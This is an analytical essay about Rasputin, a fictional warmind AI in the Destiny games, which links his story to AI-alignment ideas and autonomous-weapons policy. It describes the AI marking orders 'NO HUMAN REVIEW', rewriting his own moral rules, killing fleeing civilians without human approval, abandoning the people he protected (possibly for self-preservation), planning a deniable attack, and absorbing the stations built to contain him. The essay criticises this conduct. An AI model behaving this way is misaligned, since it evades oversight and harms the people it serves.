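# Rasputin, the Warmind of Destiny: a fictional guardian AI with its own weapons

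## Who Rasputin is, what he commands and how his makers planned to restrain him

Rasputin is an artificial intelligence in Destiny, a series of science-fiction shooter games that the American studio Bungie launched in 2014. In the story, a company builds him to protect humanity from dangers people would not foresee, and he commands armed satellites across the solar system. Warmind is the games' term for a military AI of this kind. He is also a guardian AI, meaning an AI built to protect people, with the power to act on its own judgment.

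In Destiny, an enormous sphere called the Traveler arrives in the solar system and transforms planets and moons as it passes. Humanity meets it and enters the Golden Age, a long period of prosperity with colonies on other worlds. That age ends in the Collapse, when an attacking force called the Black Fleet kills most of humanity. The survivors' descendants live in the Last City, underneath the Traveler. Their defenders are the Guardians, dead people whom the Traveler's power has revived, usually with no memory of who they were. The player is a Guardian. Each Guardian has a Ghost, a small flying machine that revives them.

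Rasputin guards the Golden Age, loses to the Black Fleet, hides for centuries, returns, and in the end destroys himself together with his weapons.

### How the games tell it

No single text tells Rasputin's whole story. The first game put most of its background on Grimoire cards, short texts that players unlocked by playing and then read on Bungie's website. Destiny 2, released in 2017, spread it over lore books, texts attached to armor and weapons, missions, and dialogue that ran for a season of a few months. Years after Rasputin's debut, GameSpot still described him as a character players knew little about. Two fan archives, Destinypedia and the Ishtar Collective, have transcribed the material.

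Almost all of the source material on Rasputin is written in a character's voice: military orders from Rasputin to his own machines, lab notes, a company's advertising, a friend's guesses. It therefore matters who is speaking and what they could have known.

Bungie also revised the story over time. Destinypedia's *Grimoire:Allies/Rasputin* reproduces a card from the first game in which several "great Warminds" fight in the Collapse and only one survives. Later texts describe a single chief Warmind with semi-independent, named parts called subminds, such as Charlemagne and Malahayati. Dialogue from a 2018 mission, in Ishtar Collective's *Pilgrimage Transcript*, explains away a related inconsistency. The player's Ghost objects that Rasputin was trapped on Earth, and Ana Bray, a Guardian who worked on him in her former life, replies that he can operate across several systems at once.

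The chronology is even less precise. Destinypedia's *Timeline* opens with a warning that nearly all events lack specific dates, and the existing dates sometimes conflict. For example, in Destinypedia's *Hardy's Set*, a group of texts about the first crewed flight to Mars, the pilot has already spent a week in the crew's quarters 90 days before launch, but 63 days before launch a general calls him while he is on vacation to say that those quarters are under construction.

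Further corrections are unlikely. On June 9, 2026, Bungie released a last update, Monument of Triumph, after which it plans no new content, though the game stays playable, according to Bungie's *Destiny 2* (2026), a support guide for players. Video Games Chronicle's *Bungie confirms it’s ending Destiny 2 updates to focus on new games* (2026) reported that Bungie promised "small character beats" in that update, but nothing in the guide concerns Rasputin. As of November 2026, Ishtar Collective's *Rasputin*, an overview of his whole story, still ended with his destruction. The update may contain a stray line about him, but these sources would almost certainly have mentioned a new chapter.

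### From safety system to Warmind

Rasputin's earliest ancestor appears to be "R", an experimental AI aboard Ares One, the ship that carries the first people to Mars to meet the Traveler. Its designer is Dr. Mihaylova, whose letters and recordings make up Destinypedia's *Mihaylova's Set*. Twenty days before launch, she notes with pride that R now writes its own code and seems to be judging the crew "like a little hidden critic". She keeps this from her colleagues. Three days before launch, the physicist Evie Calumet confronts her with printouts showing that R has been storing assessments of the project and each crew member, including a remark about one man's snoring. Mihaylova calls it an error and asks for twelve hours to fix it.

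Evie dies in a stairwell fire before the ship leaves. Destinypedia's *M. Mihaylova* suggests that Mihaylova probably arranged it, but notes that this is unconfirmed. Mihaylova has a motive and the timing fits, but the pilot's journal attributes the death to bad wiring, a weak sprinkler and a wet stair, and no text gives direct evidence of another cause.

In a letter to a journal, Mihaylova argues that an AI must have secrets to serve people well, because people will only feel comfortable if they never learn that their servant could surpass them. She adds that it won't, "because we control it". Secrecy is her policy, and she carries it out by hiding R from the crew. By then, R is already doing things she never asked for. Destinypedia's biography of Rasputin makes secrecy part of R's function, which goes further than the original texts support.

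No text states outright that R became Rasputin, but the evidence is strong. In an interview years later, Mihaylova recalls that the AI did not run the mission and that most of her code went unused there, though it "came in handy". The recording breaks off as she starts to explain where. In Ishtar Collective's *Quest*, Ana Bray learns in a bunker on the Moon of an old casing with Rasputin's symbol on it. The casing once held an emergency system for space stations that checked such things as oxygen and fuel. She concludes that the company Clovis Bray "took a safety AI and turned it into an interplanetary defense system". In verses quoted in Destinypedia's *Rasputin*, Rasputin also traces his origin to "Ares in motion".

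Clovis Bray explains most clearly what it wanted from the conversion in its own publicity, which plays when the player's Ghost scans displays in the company's Martian offices. In one display, transcribed in Ishtar Collective's *Ghost Scan*, the company describes a network that finds patterns in small data sets, then patterns among all of those patterns, so that it could "predict and eliminate threats before we know of them". In another, also transcribed in Ishtar Collective's *Ghost Scan*, it uses the example of a self-driving car that must hit either five people or one to show that whoever programs the car has to put a value on a life. The company's solution is "Black Box Morality", in which Rasputin works out his own measures of right and wrong and his makers deliberately cannot see how, so that he stays objective. The company hopes to give him full control of its defense network within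 50 years.

This is advertising, and its argument is flawed. If the engineers cannot see how Rasputin reaches a moral judgment, they cannot bend it to suit themselves, which is the advertised benefit, but they also cannot find mistakes in it.

Ana Bray, then a psycholinguist at the company, had the job of teaching him to think without supervision. She gave him literature, philosophy and music, according to Destinypedia's *Ana Bray*, and ran him through simulations to develop his value judgments, rather than writing rules for each kind of problem. In her lab notes, in Ishtar Collective's *The Ghost Synapse*, she defines thinking as combining existing information to form new meaning, and he meets that definition. He replaces her screensaver with a painting of a Martian sunset, then throws out the communications protocols she wrote for him, designs his own voice and begins upgrading satellites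 with abilities that she cannot identify. She recognizes that this was her goal, but she also realizes that she never taught him trust, and asks whether people can be sure of trusting him.

### What he commands and what he decides alone

His main weapons are the Warsats, armed satellites that number in the thousands according to the earliest card. Another card gives a hundred thousand, but that figure comes from the Guardian Cayde's comic impression of a colleague, so the lower one is safer. On the ground he has bunkers and Frames, which are robot workers and soldiers. He can also use SIVA, a nanotechnology that takes matter apart and rebuilds it as something else. He designs weapons too. A third display, in Ishtar Collective's *Ghost Scan*, advertises a catalogue of more than 150 projects, from infantry guns to planetary cannons, on which he and the company's engineers work together, and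 calls him "our new commander and protector".

Several decisions are his alone:

- When to strike. After he regains his network he bombards a battle between two alien armies on Mars, on nobody's order but his own.
- Which systems he controls. When warming ice on Mars exposes signs of an alien presence, in the order entitled *Rasputin* in the Ishtar Collective's archive, he takes over the planet's atmospheric defenses himself.
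- Who may see his orders. Some of them carry the marking "NO HUMAN REVIEW".
- Which moral rules bind him. He can reset what he calls his moral structures, in one emergency to TWILIGHT EXIGENT, which lets him kill people, and in another to MIDNIGHT EXIGENT, under which he gives up protecting the population.

The marking on the third item would be pointless unless people reviewed some of his other orders, so people must have had at least some oversight of him during the Golden Age. It is unclear how much they had, or whether the company ever completed its five-decade handover.

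"Alone" also needs a qualification, because Rasputin's subminds do not always share his view, and outsiders can evidently approach them separately. Destinypedia recounts that the submind Malahayati raises concerns about SIVA while Clovis Bray is still developing it. Much later, a visitor from a hidden city on Neptune asks her to delete all mention of the city from Rasputin's archives.

### The plan to restrain him

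Clovis Bray's displays promised visitors a protector, but the company was preparing for the day Rasputin stopped obeying. The evidence is in Ishtar Collective's *Legacy Pt 2*, a story in which Ana, now a Guardian with no memory of her old job, flies to a derelict station above Uranus with her Ghost, Jinju, and with Rasputin on the radio. From the company's files and a half-broken robot manager, they piece together a plan that runs roughly as follows.

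1. Rasputin becomes "insubordinate". The word is Jinju's, and she does not report who was to make that finding or on what evidence.
2. A set of Pillory stations splits up his mind. Destinypedia, summarizing the preceding story, counts twelve facilities, each under quarantine so that nobody else can get at the pieces. The files include a model of the foundations of his mind, which Ana thinks would keep the divided parts stable.
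3. A program named ECHO then starts. Its two ships carry crews of Exos, human minds in machine bodies, whose task is to found a colony at two sites and oversee the development of embryos there. Greenhouses on the station grow the colony's food.
4. There may have been a replacement, too. The company was matching Rasputin's basic core with possible Exo hosts, and Ana wonders if it meant to clone him, or to build an AI with "more limiters than a Warmind". Jinju finds nothing conclusive.

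The manager tells Ana that she helped with the Pillory stations and chose the crews. It cannot tell her whether they volunteered.

ECHO fails because the Collapse reaches the station and the power goes out before ECHO-1 can leave its bay. One Exo aboard wakes, dies and resets 2,625 times, by Destinypedia's count. When Ana arrives, he mistakes her for his jailer and shoots her. As she and Ana leave, Jinju mentions that Rasputin reports one of the company's numbered sites, Clovis-9, as "78% assimilated into his sovereignty". The manager's answers imply that sites 1 to 12 are the Pillory stations. If so, Rasputin is absorbing part of the network that his makers built to hold him. Ana and Jinju treat his report as a joke about how dramatic he is.

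Ana concludes that the makers never intended to reset Rasputin: "They just assumed he would win. The Pillory is a last-ditch panic room." The best evidence for her view is ECHO, since people who trusted their containment would have had less reason to prepare a second humanity somewhere else. But when she puts the idea to the station manager, it replies twice that it has no access to the relevant directories. A distant colony is also useful insurance against many disasters besides a rebellious Warmind. And the makers would probably not have built twelve stations, and worked out how to keep a divided mind stable, if they had already written the fight off as lost. Ana's own earlier guess, a "restart button", also conflicts with her conclusion. The files fit a more modest reading at least as well, that the makers thought he might win and did not want to rely only on the Pillory.

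The plan has another weakness, which Ana does not mention. Black Box Morality hides Rasputin's values from the people who would have to declare him insubordinate, so they could judge him only by his actions. Because he is a Warmind, his first act of disobedience might be a major one.

### Earlier guardian AIs

Writers worried about guardian machines long before Destiny. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots directed to serve people and "guard men from harm" take away every tool, hobby and habit that might hurt anyone, and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. Unlike these robots, which protect each individual, Rasputin is charged with protecting humanity as a whole. He leaves people free to live as they like but may count some of them as acceptable losses.

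Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is closer to Mihaylova's letter. Four Machines run the world economy and quietly arrange small setbacks for people who oppose them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that they are steering humanity for its own good and won't explain themselves because the knowledge would hurt people's pride. Mihaylova wants to keep her AI's abilities secret for nearly the same reason.

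The closest match to Rasputin's arsenal is in the film "Colossus: The Forbin Project" (1970). The United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles, and the computer soon uses them to enforce its own orders. Its designers have sealed it inside a mountain behind lethal defenses so that no one can interfere with it. They have to improvise when they want to switch it off, whereas Clovis Bray planned in advance how to restrain Rasputin.

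## Titan: Rasputin shoots down an evacuation shuttle

In the last hours of the Golden Age, Rasputin destroys a shuttle full of civilians fleeing Saturn's moon Titan. He does it to stop a scientist from leaving with her data. The story is in Destinypedia's *Last Days on Kraken Mare*, a transcription of a lore book that Bungie added to Destiny 2 in 2019.

The name Rasputin never appears in the book. Its characters mention "the Warmind" and AI-COM, the command that the soldiers on Titan serve. Destinypedia's biography of Rasputin lists AI-COM/RSPN among his names and attributes the strike to him, as Bungie very probably intended.

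### The evacuation and the strike

New Pacific Arcology is a domed city of 2.9 million people in a sea of liquid methane. AIs have ordered everyone to leave, and the city's administrator, Mia van der Venne, decides to comply. The only way to move so many people is to freeze them in pods and ship them as bulk freight. One of her staff warns that this will cause deaths, and that the alarm might be false. Then news arrives that the Traveler has abandoned its work on Jupiter's moon Io and is accelerating toward Earth.

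A squad of Exos lands in the middle of the evacuation. Their leader, Morgan-2, has come to contain the data of a scientist named Shanice Pell, whose deep-space probe has apparently found something. Mia objects that the city is legally autonomous and does not allow deadly weapons. Morgan replies that the emergency now in effect, called CARRHAE WHITE, lets her use force where and how she sees fit. She cuts the city's satellite links, except for text and basic flight data, and does not explain what Pell's data is.

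Mia agrees to escort the Exos to Pell's lab but secretly works against them. A direct warning might give her away to a watching AI, so she lets a hold order expire instead. This causes a security robot to detain an executive of Clovis Bray, the company that built Rasputin. The company sends a team to resolve the matter, and the team's unexpected movement sets off Pell's alarm programs. Pell correctly concludes that someone is after her, and she and her lab escape on an evacuation shuttle before the Exos arrive.

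A Warsat, one of Rasputin's armed satellites, then fires an X-ray laser that ignites the shuttle's propellant. Mia watches the debris sink into the sea. The book gives no passenger count.

While Mia, Morgan and the ethicist David Korosec argue over what just happened, an unseen mass starts to pull Titan out of shape. When the mass vanishes, the moon springs back, and the resulting quake and wave bring down one of the city's domes. The last chapter ends with the wave heading towards a diver. Nobody in the book learns whether Pell's data was dangerous. Destinypedia's biography describes it as information about the Darkness, the power behind the Black Fleet, but Morgan says only "It came from inside the—" before she stops herself.

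### Whether the Warsats killed others

Destinypedia's biography also states that Rasputin went on to kill everyone who tried to flee Titan. An editor has tagged the sentence "citation needed", and the lore book does not support it, since it describes only one strike on one shuttle.

The later chapters suggest otherwise. In the city's distress call, which Ishtar Collective's *SUNDOWN DISTRESS* also transcribes, ships are still carrying frozen residents to the orbital lifters, and the city asks every available vessel to collect refugees. The city warns them about tides and quakes, but not about satellites shooting at them. Just before the quake, a supercarrier is trying to leave with another load. After the quake, one of Morgan's Exos stands in the open, guiding the diver toward safety with a laser.

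Other ships may also have been hit, since the city has lost contact with every ship and station around Saturn and the book ends before the evacuation does. But a mass killing of refugees would defeat the purpose of the evacuation order, making this a completely different case from a strike with a stated purpose. On the available evidence, it is best to leave out the claim that one occurred.

### Korosec's two positions

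Korosec is famous for his theory of the Traveler's morality, and admirers call him the Good Man, which he hates. When Mia's staff doubt the order to evacuate, he assures them that the AIs behind it "couldn't issue an evacuation order unless it was Right." He explains that the AIs use an extrapolation of human morality that their builders tested in trillions of simulations.

The idea closely resembles the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and that it should act where those idealized wishes agree. Yudkowsky was describing a goal, but Korosec claims that the builders have achieved it, and he cites the testing as evidence.

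Testing cannot support that much. It can show that an AI chose well in trillions of simulated cases, but the Collapse may be unlike any of them. Inspecting the AI's reasoning would help, but Black Box Morality ruled that out, if Clovis Bray really practiced it.

After the strike, it is Morgan who says that the Warminds are too smart to be wrong. Korosec tells her that intelligence is "semiorthogonal to morality" and that the Warminds "can be smart without being right". This is close to the orthogonality thesis in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Korosec doesn't explain what he is conceding with "semi".

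His two positions are partly compatible. He still believes that people built the Warminds to live within human morality, but he gives up the claim that they therefore cannot fail. Orthogonality defeats Morgan's argument, since intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good values, but it doesn't show that this decision was wrong. Rasputin could have had bad values, or good values and a mistaken belief about the data. Morgan's faith in Rasputin's intelligence is more reasonable on the factual question than on the moral one.

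Philosophers still disagree about how much follows from orthogonality. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that it holds for intelligence in the narrow sense of skill at reaching given goals, but that the fear of machines escaping human control assumes a more general intelligence. A generally intelligent system might also reflect on its goals. Rasputin can do that and can change his own moral rules, but this doesn't guarantee that he will change them for the better.

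Yudkowsky himself has become pessimistic about building what Korosec describes. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he discussed two approaches. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that it could safely act without letting humans stop it. The other is to build an AI that has imperfect goals but accepts correction. He considered both unworkable with existing methods, especially the first. People on Titan have apparently accepted an AI they cannot stop because its values are supposedly perfect.

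Korosec's remedy is to look at the data himself. "You know I can be sure," he tells Morgan. He has just stopped treating the Warminds as infallible, but now he treats his own judgment that way. A second opinion would still be useful, even from someone overconfident, but his comes too late to save the passengers, who are already dead.

### TWILIGHT EXIGENT as a decision rule

Korosec infers from the shot that the rules have changed. He says Warminds do not kill people unless they are in TWILIGHT EXIGENT. Morgan explains that under this setting, Warminds assume everyone will die without protective action, and try to maximize survival instead of minimizing harm.

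This lifts the ban on killing, so that deaths can be weighed against other deaths. It also changes how much a passenger loses by being killed. Normally she loses a life that would have continued, but if she was almost certainly going to die anyway, she loses only her small chance of survival.

As a simple rule, Rasputin should fire if the risk from letting the data escape, multiplied by the number of expected survivors the data threatens, is greater than the number of expected survivors on the shuttle. The break-even risk is the number of expected survivors on the shuttle divided by the number the data threatens. Suppose the shuttle carries 500 passengers, the strike contains the data completely, and the data threatens a population as large as the city's 2.9 million. All the figures except the 2.9 million are invented.

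| Assumed chance of survival | Expected survivors on the shuttle | Expected survivors under threat | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone would otherwise live | 500 | 2,900,000 | 0.017% |
| 0.1% for both groups | 0.5 | 2,900 | 0.017% |
| 0.1% for passengers, 1% for the others | 0.5 | 29,000 | 0.0017% |
| 10% for passengers, 1% for the others | 50 | 29,000 | 0.17% |

Assuming that everyone is doomed doesn't change the threshold if the assumption applies equally to the passengers and the people the strike protects. Morgan says "Death is cheap," but that would discount the lives of both groups. The threshold falls tenfold only if the passengers are a tenth as likely to survive as the others.

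It's not obvious why they would. The passengers have already left a moon that is about to become uninhabitable. If the strike is meant to protect people still in the city, the last row seems more realistic than the third and makes the strike harder to justify. The third row would make sense if the data endangered people in some much safer refuge. Morgan never says whom the strike protects.

Korosec suspects that copies of the data remain in Pell's lab, and Morgan doesn't deny it. If the strike removes only half of the danger, the break-even risk in the first row doubles to about 0.034%. But the data might threaten all of humanity. With 10 billion lives at stake, counted in full, a risk of one in 20 million would justify killing 500 people. No one could estimate a risk that precisely during an invasion, so at that scale the rule permits a strike on almost anything that Rasputin considers slightly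 dangerous.

In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent people aboard. The court rejected the argument that doomed passengers count for less, holding that human life has the same protection however little of it remains. It also doubted that anyone on the ground could know enough about the situation on the plane. But it treated separately attacks aimed at destroying the political community as a whole, which are closer to what Titan faces. The ruling is therefore a strong objection to discounting the passengers, though it doesn't settle whether a state may ever sacrifice them.

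### Morgan's defense and Mia's reply

Morgan did not want the strike. She shouts that she came so that Pell "wouldn't have to die", and asks why Mia didn't understand that Morgan was "the humane option". If Mia had cooperated, the Exos would probably have secured the data without destroying a shuttle. Morgan also had little time, and if the data was dangerous to know about, she had a reason not to describe it.

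Mia answers that Morgan should have told her. Morgan asks whether Mia would have believed it, and points out that Mia had shown her weapons and said her team was prepared to kill.

I think most readers would agree that Mia wins this exchange, because there were two things to tell her and only one was secret.

  

Morgan could have said in one sentence that a Warsat would fire on any ship that carried the data away, without revealing what the data contained. Instead, her threat was about Mia's own safety and the Exos' guns. A threat can only deter people who know about it, and Mia had no reason to guess that a Warsat would fire. She hadn't seen a gun in nearly 50 years, and in her society governments never use force against people.

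Mia bears some blame because she knew that armed soldiers considered the matter an extreme emergency, and she chose to deceive them in a way that involved other evacuees. She might have done the same after a full warning if she thought it was a bluff, but then she would have knowingly risked the passengers' lives. Without that warning, she could not weigh the risk to them.

### Rules on human judgment in the use of force

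When Mia asks who ordered the operation, the narrator says the right question is "not who ordered this, but what". No human appears to choose the shuttle as a target or approve the shot. Morgan has a human mind and is on the scene, but nothing suggests that she could have called off the shot.

The main US rule on such weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means that humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not manually control each shot. The directive does not ban weapons that select and engage targets on their own, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses.

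How Rasputin would fare under this standard depends on what "appropriate" means, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. A defender of the strike could say that people exercised their judgment years earlier, when they built TWILIGHT EXIGENT. That seems a stretch, since they could not have had this shuttle in mind. The directive's more specific provisions are harder to get around:

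- A weapon must keep within limits of time and place that match its commanders' intentions, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. Rasputin asks no one.
- A change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, requires new testing. Rasputin changes his moral rules in the middle of a crisis, and it is unknown whether anyone tested him under the new ones.
- Senior officials must approve a covered system before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need", but the waiver comes from a person, and Congress must be notified.

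The directive may soon change. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that President Trump ordered a rewrite on June 5, 2026. It was due by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text apparently still applies. Liang also described a Senate draft that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and records of how a system selected its targets. Korosec could have examined such records after the strike, but not in time to prevent it.

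In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official says that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. On Titan there is no operator to hold responsible. Morgan tells Mia that the deaths are her fault, although Mia had no say over the weapon.

Just Security also raises the problem that autonomy may come to lie less in individual weapons than in the network that connects them. A Warsat that fires at an assigned target has little autonomy of its own. Rasputin makes the important decision, and a rule written for individual weapons could fail to cover it.

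In November 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed on the principle that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work, and Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included it.

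Bessent's wording also leaves unclear whether an AI could take a shot like the one on Titan autonomously. He said that humans should be involved in any military decision an AI makes, which would cover the shot. But he ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions", and one satellite firing once at a shuttle might not count as one. Sending Morgan's team might count, and someone with a human mind was in charge of that operation on the ground but could do nothing about the shot.

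## The Collapse and after: standing down, a plan to attack the Traveler, and the Iron Lords

On Titan, Rasputin kills people because he expects this to save others. Later in the same invasion, he stops protecting people and goes into hiding. When he wakes, long after the Black Fleet has left, he decides not to resume protecting them. Three Grimoire cards contain his orders from this period, and Destinypedia has transcribed them word for word. The orders are full of unexplained code names, so translating them into plain English requires some guessing.

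### Standing down

Rasputin sends this order to all his forces, over an unsecured channel, when he is about to lose the war.

| Wording | Plain meaning | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| CAUTERIZE. DISPERSE. ESTIVATE. | Seal off the damage, scatter and go dormant | Fairly certain; to estivate is to sleep through a hot or dry season |
| FENRIR HEART reports complete operational mortality | One force or program has lost everything | The loss is clear, the name is not |
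| SURTR DROWN in progress but negative effect | Another operation is under way and failing | The failure is clear, the name is not |
| Forecasts unanimously predict terminal VOLUSPA failure | Every forecast has the main defense collapsing | A guess; Voluspa is also the name of a submind |
| HARD CIVILIZATION KILL EVENT | Something is destroying human civilization | Clear |
| YUGA SUNDOWN | The age is over, so shut down | Partly a guess; a yuga is an age of the world in Hindu thought |
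| Cancel counterforce objectives | Stop attacking the enemy's forces | Clear |
| Cancel population protection objectives | Stop protecting people | Clear |
| Format moral structures for MIDNIGHT EXIGENT | Switch to a different set of moral rules | Clear, but the order doesn't list the rules |
| Execute long hold for reactivation | Wait until something wakes you | Clear |

The forecasts justify calling off the futile attacks on the fleet, but not abandoning the population. Satellites that can't stop the Black Fleet might still warn or guide a refugee ship. The best defense of the order is that any satellite that helped people would also have given away its position, but Rasputin doesn't make that argument. The forecasts are unanimous, but their agreement adds little if they all came from one mind working with the same data.

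Players have read the order as desertion, as a way to save forces for a later war, and as self-preservation.

Most of the evidence for desertion comes from Rasputin. In *Ghost Fragment: Mysteries*, a card the fan GhostDante quotes in *Why Rasputin NEVER shot the Traveler; and the downfall of similar misconceptions*, he recalls that he "cast off the shield" and shrugged so that "the billions fell off me". The poems he leaves to Ana Bray, in Destinypedia's *Lore:Persona*, are harsher. He gives the subject of one as "The Collapse, Humanity falls, I Hide" and lists terror, failure and shame among its emotions. In another he writes of "Objectives placed in cowardice". But he assembles these poems at the end of his life, when he regrets a great deal, so they are better evidence of how he judges the decision by then than of why he made it.

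The wording of the order favors the second reading. Rasputin disperses his forces and tells them to await reactivation, which he would not need to do if he had given up. In the *Mysteries* card he also stresses that his makers built him to learn and to win, and that "now I see the way". In the forum discussion of GhostDante's post, a fan called Arcmind argues that Rasputin is overriding his core programming only until the danger is over. The plan to attack the Traveler gives this view some support. Rasputin wrote it for a time when MIDNIGHT EXIGENT already applies, yet it lists "human/neohuman survival" as a concern. He may therefore have dropped the duty to protect the people then alive but kept the goal of preserving the species.

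Destinypedia's biography of Rasputin interprets MIDNIGHT EXIGENT as putting long-term survival first, and suggests that this means his own survival. Lord Saladin, who survived fighting him, warns that Rasputin has not been simply a Warmind "for a very long time". One fan in the same discussion takes this to mean that Rasputin, who once chose only how to reach a fixed goal, now chooses the goal as well.

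It's hard to tell these two motives apart from the stand-down alone, because Rasputin commands the hidden forces and has to survive if they are ever to return. The difference should appear when he wakes. If he was saving his forces for humanity, he should then use them to help humanity again. Either motive is compatible with the charge that he deserted the people alive at the time.

### The plan to attack the Traveler

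Rasputin writes ABHORRENT IMPERATIVE as a contingency order, to take effect only in certain circumstances. In its own order, it runs as follows.

1. **Conditions.** An emergency of the CARRHAE type is in force, as on Titan. The security state is EGYPTIAN, which probably means an information lockdown, because another of his orders closes off public sources to "SECURE ISIS", and Isis is an Egyptian goddess. The threat has one of two extreme ranks. One of them, "outside context", is likely a borrowing from Iain M. Banks's novel *Excession*, according to Destinypedia, where it describes a problem without precedent that most civilizations meet only once. VOLUSPA is failing and YUGA is in SUNDOWN. Rasputin has given more freedom to "outboard resilient instances", perhaps subminds or detached copies of himself. Civilization is being destroyed, and his morality is set to MIDNIGHT.
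2. **Trigger.** Surveillance indicates that the Traveler, written [O], is about to leave.
3. **Action.** His forces activate something called LOKI CROWN, release all their "caedometric and noetic" weapons and stop the Traveler from leaving "by any means available". The two adjectives come from words for cutting or killing and for the mind, but how the weapons work is a guess.
4. **Intended effect.** The attack should "coerce pseudoaltruistic [O] defensive action" and "defer civilization kill". Put simply, the Traveler will have to fight for its own life, and this will protect humanity for a while.

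The order is marked "NO HUMAN REVIEW" and "NO AI-COM REVIEW". AI-COM is the command that Rasputin and the soldiers on Titan belong to, so he has excluded both people and any other AI in that command that might object. He also wants the authorization to be "deniable". Destinypedia takes this to mean that he would act through proxies to escape blame, although few people would be left to blame him. He may have been thinking of the Traveler instead. If it couldn't tell who had shot it, it might assume that the Black Fleet had, and fight back.

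The plan can't work as a deterrent because it is secret. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but hasn't yet announced it, so the machine deters nobody. Likewise, a threat the Traveler has never heard can't make it decide to stay, so the plan can work only by physically crippling it.

The plan also has to damage the Traveler enough to keep it from leaving, but not so much that it can't drive off a fleet that has beaten Rasputin. Nothing in the order suggests that he knows how much damage that is, and firing all his most powerful weapons is an odd way to aim for it. Destinypedia describes LOKI CROWN as an earlier version of the plan, which Clovis Bray devised to destroy the Traveler.

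The plan also depends on Rasputin being right that the Traveler is leaving. Suppose humanity has a chance *s* of surviving if the Traveler stays willingly, a smaller chance *c* if Rasputin cripples it, and no chance if it leaves. If *q* is the probability that it really is leaving, then holding fire gives humanity a chance of (1 − *q*) × *s*. Shooting is better only if *c* is larger than that, so *q* must exceed 1 − *c*/*s*. With invented figures of 50% for a willing Traveler and 10% for a crippled one, he would have to be more than 80% sure. If the chance with a crippled Traveler were 40%, he would only have to be more than 20% sure. The order sets no such threshold and requires only that surveillance "indicate" a departure.

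He also assumes that humanity would be lost if the Traveler left. That is plausible, but the Black Fleet is the Traveler's enemy and might have followed it out of the solar system.

### Whether he fired

For years, many players believed that Rasputin did attack the Traveler. Phil Hornshaw set out the theory in GameSpot's *Destiny 2's Latest Quest Could Be The Next Step To Changing Everything*. The Traveler had once raised another species, the Eliksni, and there were hints that it abandoned them when its enemies came. After the Collapse, it lay disabled above Earth, and those enemies were gone. All of this makes sense if Rasputin saw it preparing to flee and shot it. The stand-down order supports the theory because in it Rasputin declares SUNDOWN and MIDNIGHT, two of the conditions for the attack.

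GhostDante, with help from other fans, argues the opposite. One of their arguments is that ABHORRENT IMPERATIVE is a plan, not a record of an attack, because its log number is V101, and Rasputin first detects the invaders at V113 and stands down at V120. This is right, but it doesn't prove much, since he could have carried out the plan later.

The log numbers are also not fully reliable. One order begins with V156 and ends with V55. In Destinypedia's *Lore:The Liar*, an order numbered V149 appears to date from the Golden Age, before the stand-down at V120. But in Ishtar Collective's *More Than a Weapon IV*, Ana Bray places the same project in the Dark Age, the period after the Collapse, which would put V149 back in sequence.

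Rasputin signs off at the end of the stand-down order, but he probably meant some of his forces to stay awake and carry out the attack without him. The attack requires SUNDOWN and MIDNIGHT, and he declares both in that same order. If signing off kept him from reaching the decision to attack, as another argument holds, he had written a plan that could hardly ever run.

GhostDante also points to a card in which a knife with "a million blades" cuts the Traveler, and notes that the Darkness offers its victims knives elsewhere in the game. But Rasputin also fights with "aurora knives", so the card doesn't rule him out.

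The best evidence that Rasputin did not shoot the Traveler is in the *Mysteries* card. After admitting that he shrugged off the billions, Rasputin adds that "the gardener", meaning the Traveler, "did not shrug and make herself alone". He is contrasting the Traveler's conduct with his own, which makes little sense if it stayed only because he had crippled it. One fan makes this point in the discussion of GhostDante's post, replying to another who still thought that Rasputin had fired.

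Bungie revived the dispute in the 2020 season. In the previous season, Osiris, a former leader of the Guardians, had confronted Rasputin over something in his past, and Hornshaw guessed that it was the shot. A new quest, "The Lie", was about Rasputin's killing of an Exo named Felwinter, although it had seemed likely to confirm Hornshaw's guess. GameSpot's *Destiny 2's The Lie Quest Fixed In New Update* (2020) acknowledged that this might not be the hoped-for revelation, "at least so far".

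Later texts make the theory even less likely. According to Destinypedia's *Collapse*, the alien queen Savathûn betrayed one of the Black Fleet's commanders and apparently tricked the fleet's master into leaving, which explains how anyone survived even if nobody forced the Traveler to defend them. In his poems, Rasputin confesses to hiding and to killing Felwinter, but not to shooting the Traveler. One poem begins "I refrained" and describes his spears lying under the mountains.

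Rasputin very probably didn't fire, although this isn't explicit in any of these texts. Destinypedia states that he never invoked the order because the Traveler chose to stay, but an editor has tagged the sentence "citation needed". The *Mysteries* card would be the obvious source to cite. The order remains in existence after the Collapse, and an enemy named Eramis later gets hold of it, as PC Gamer's *Destiny 2 just dropped its biggest twist* reported.

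### Felwinter

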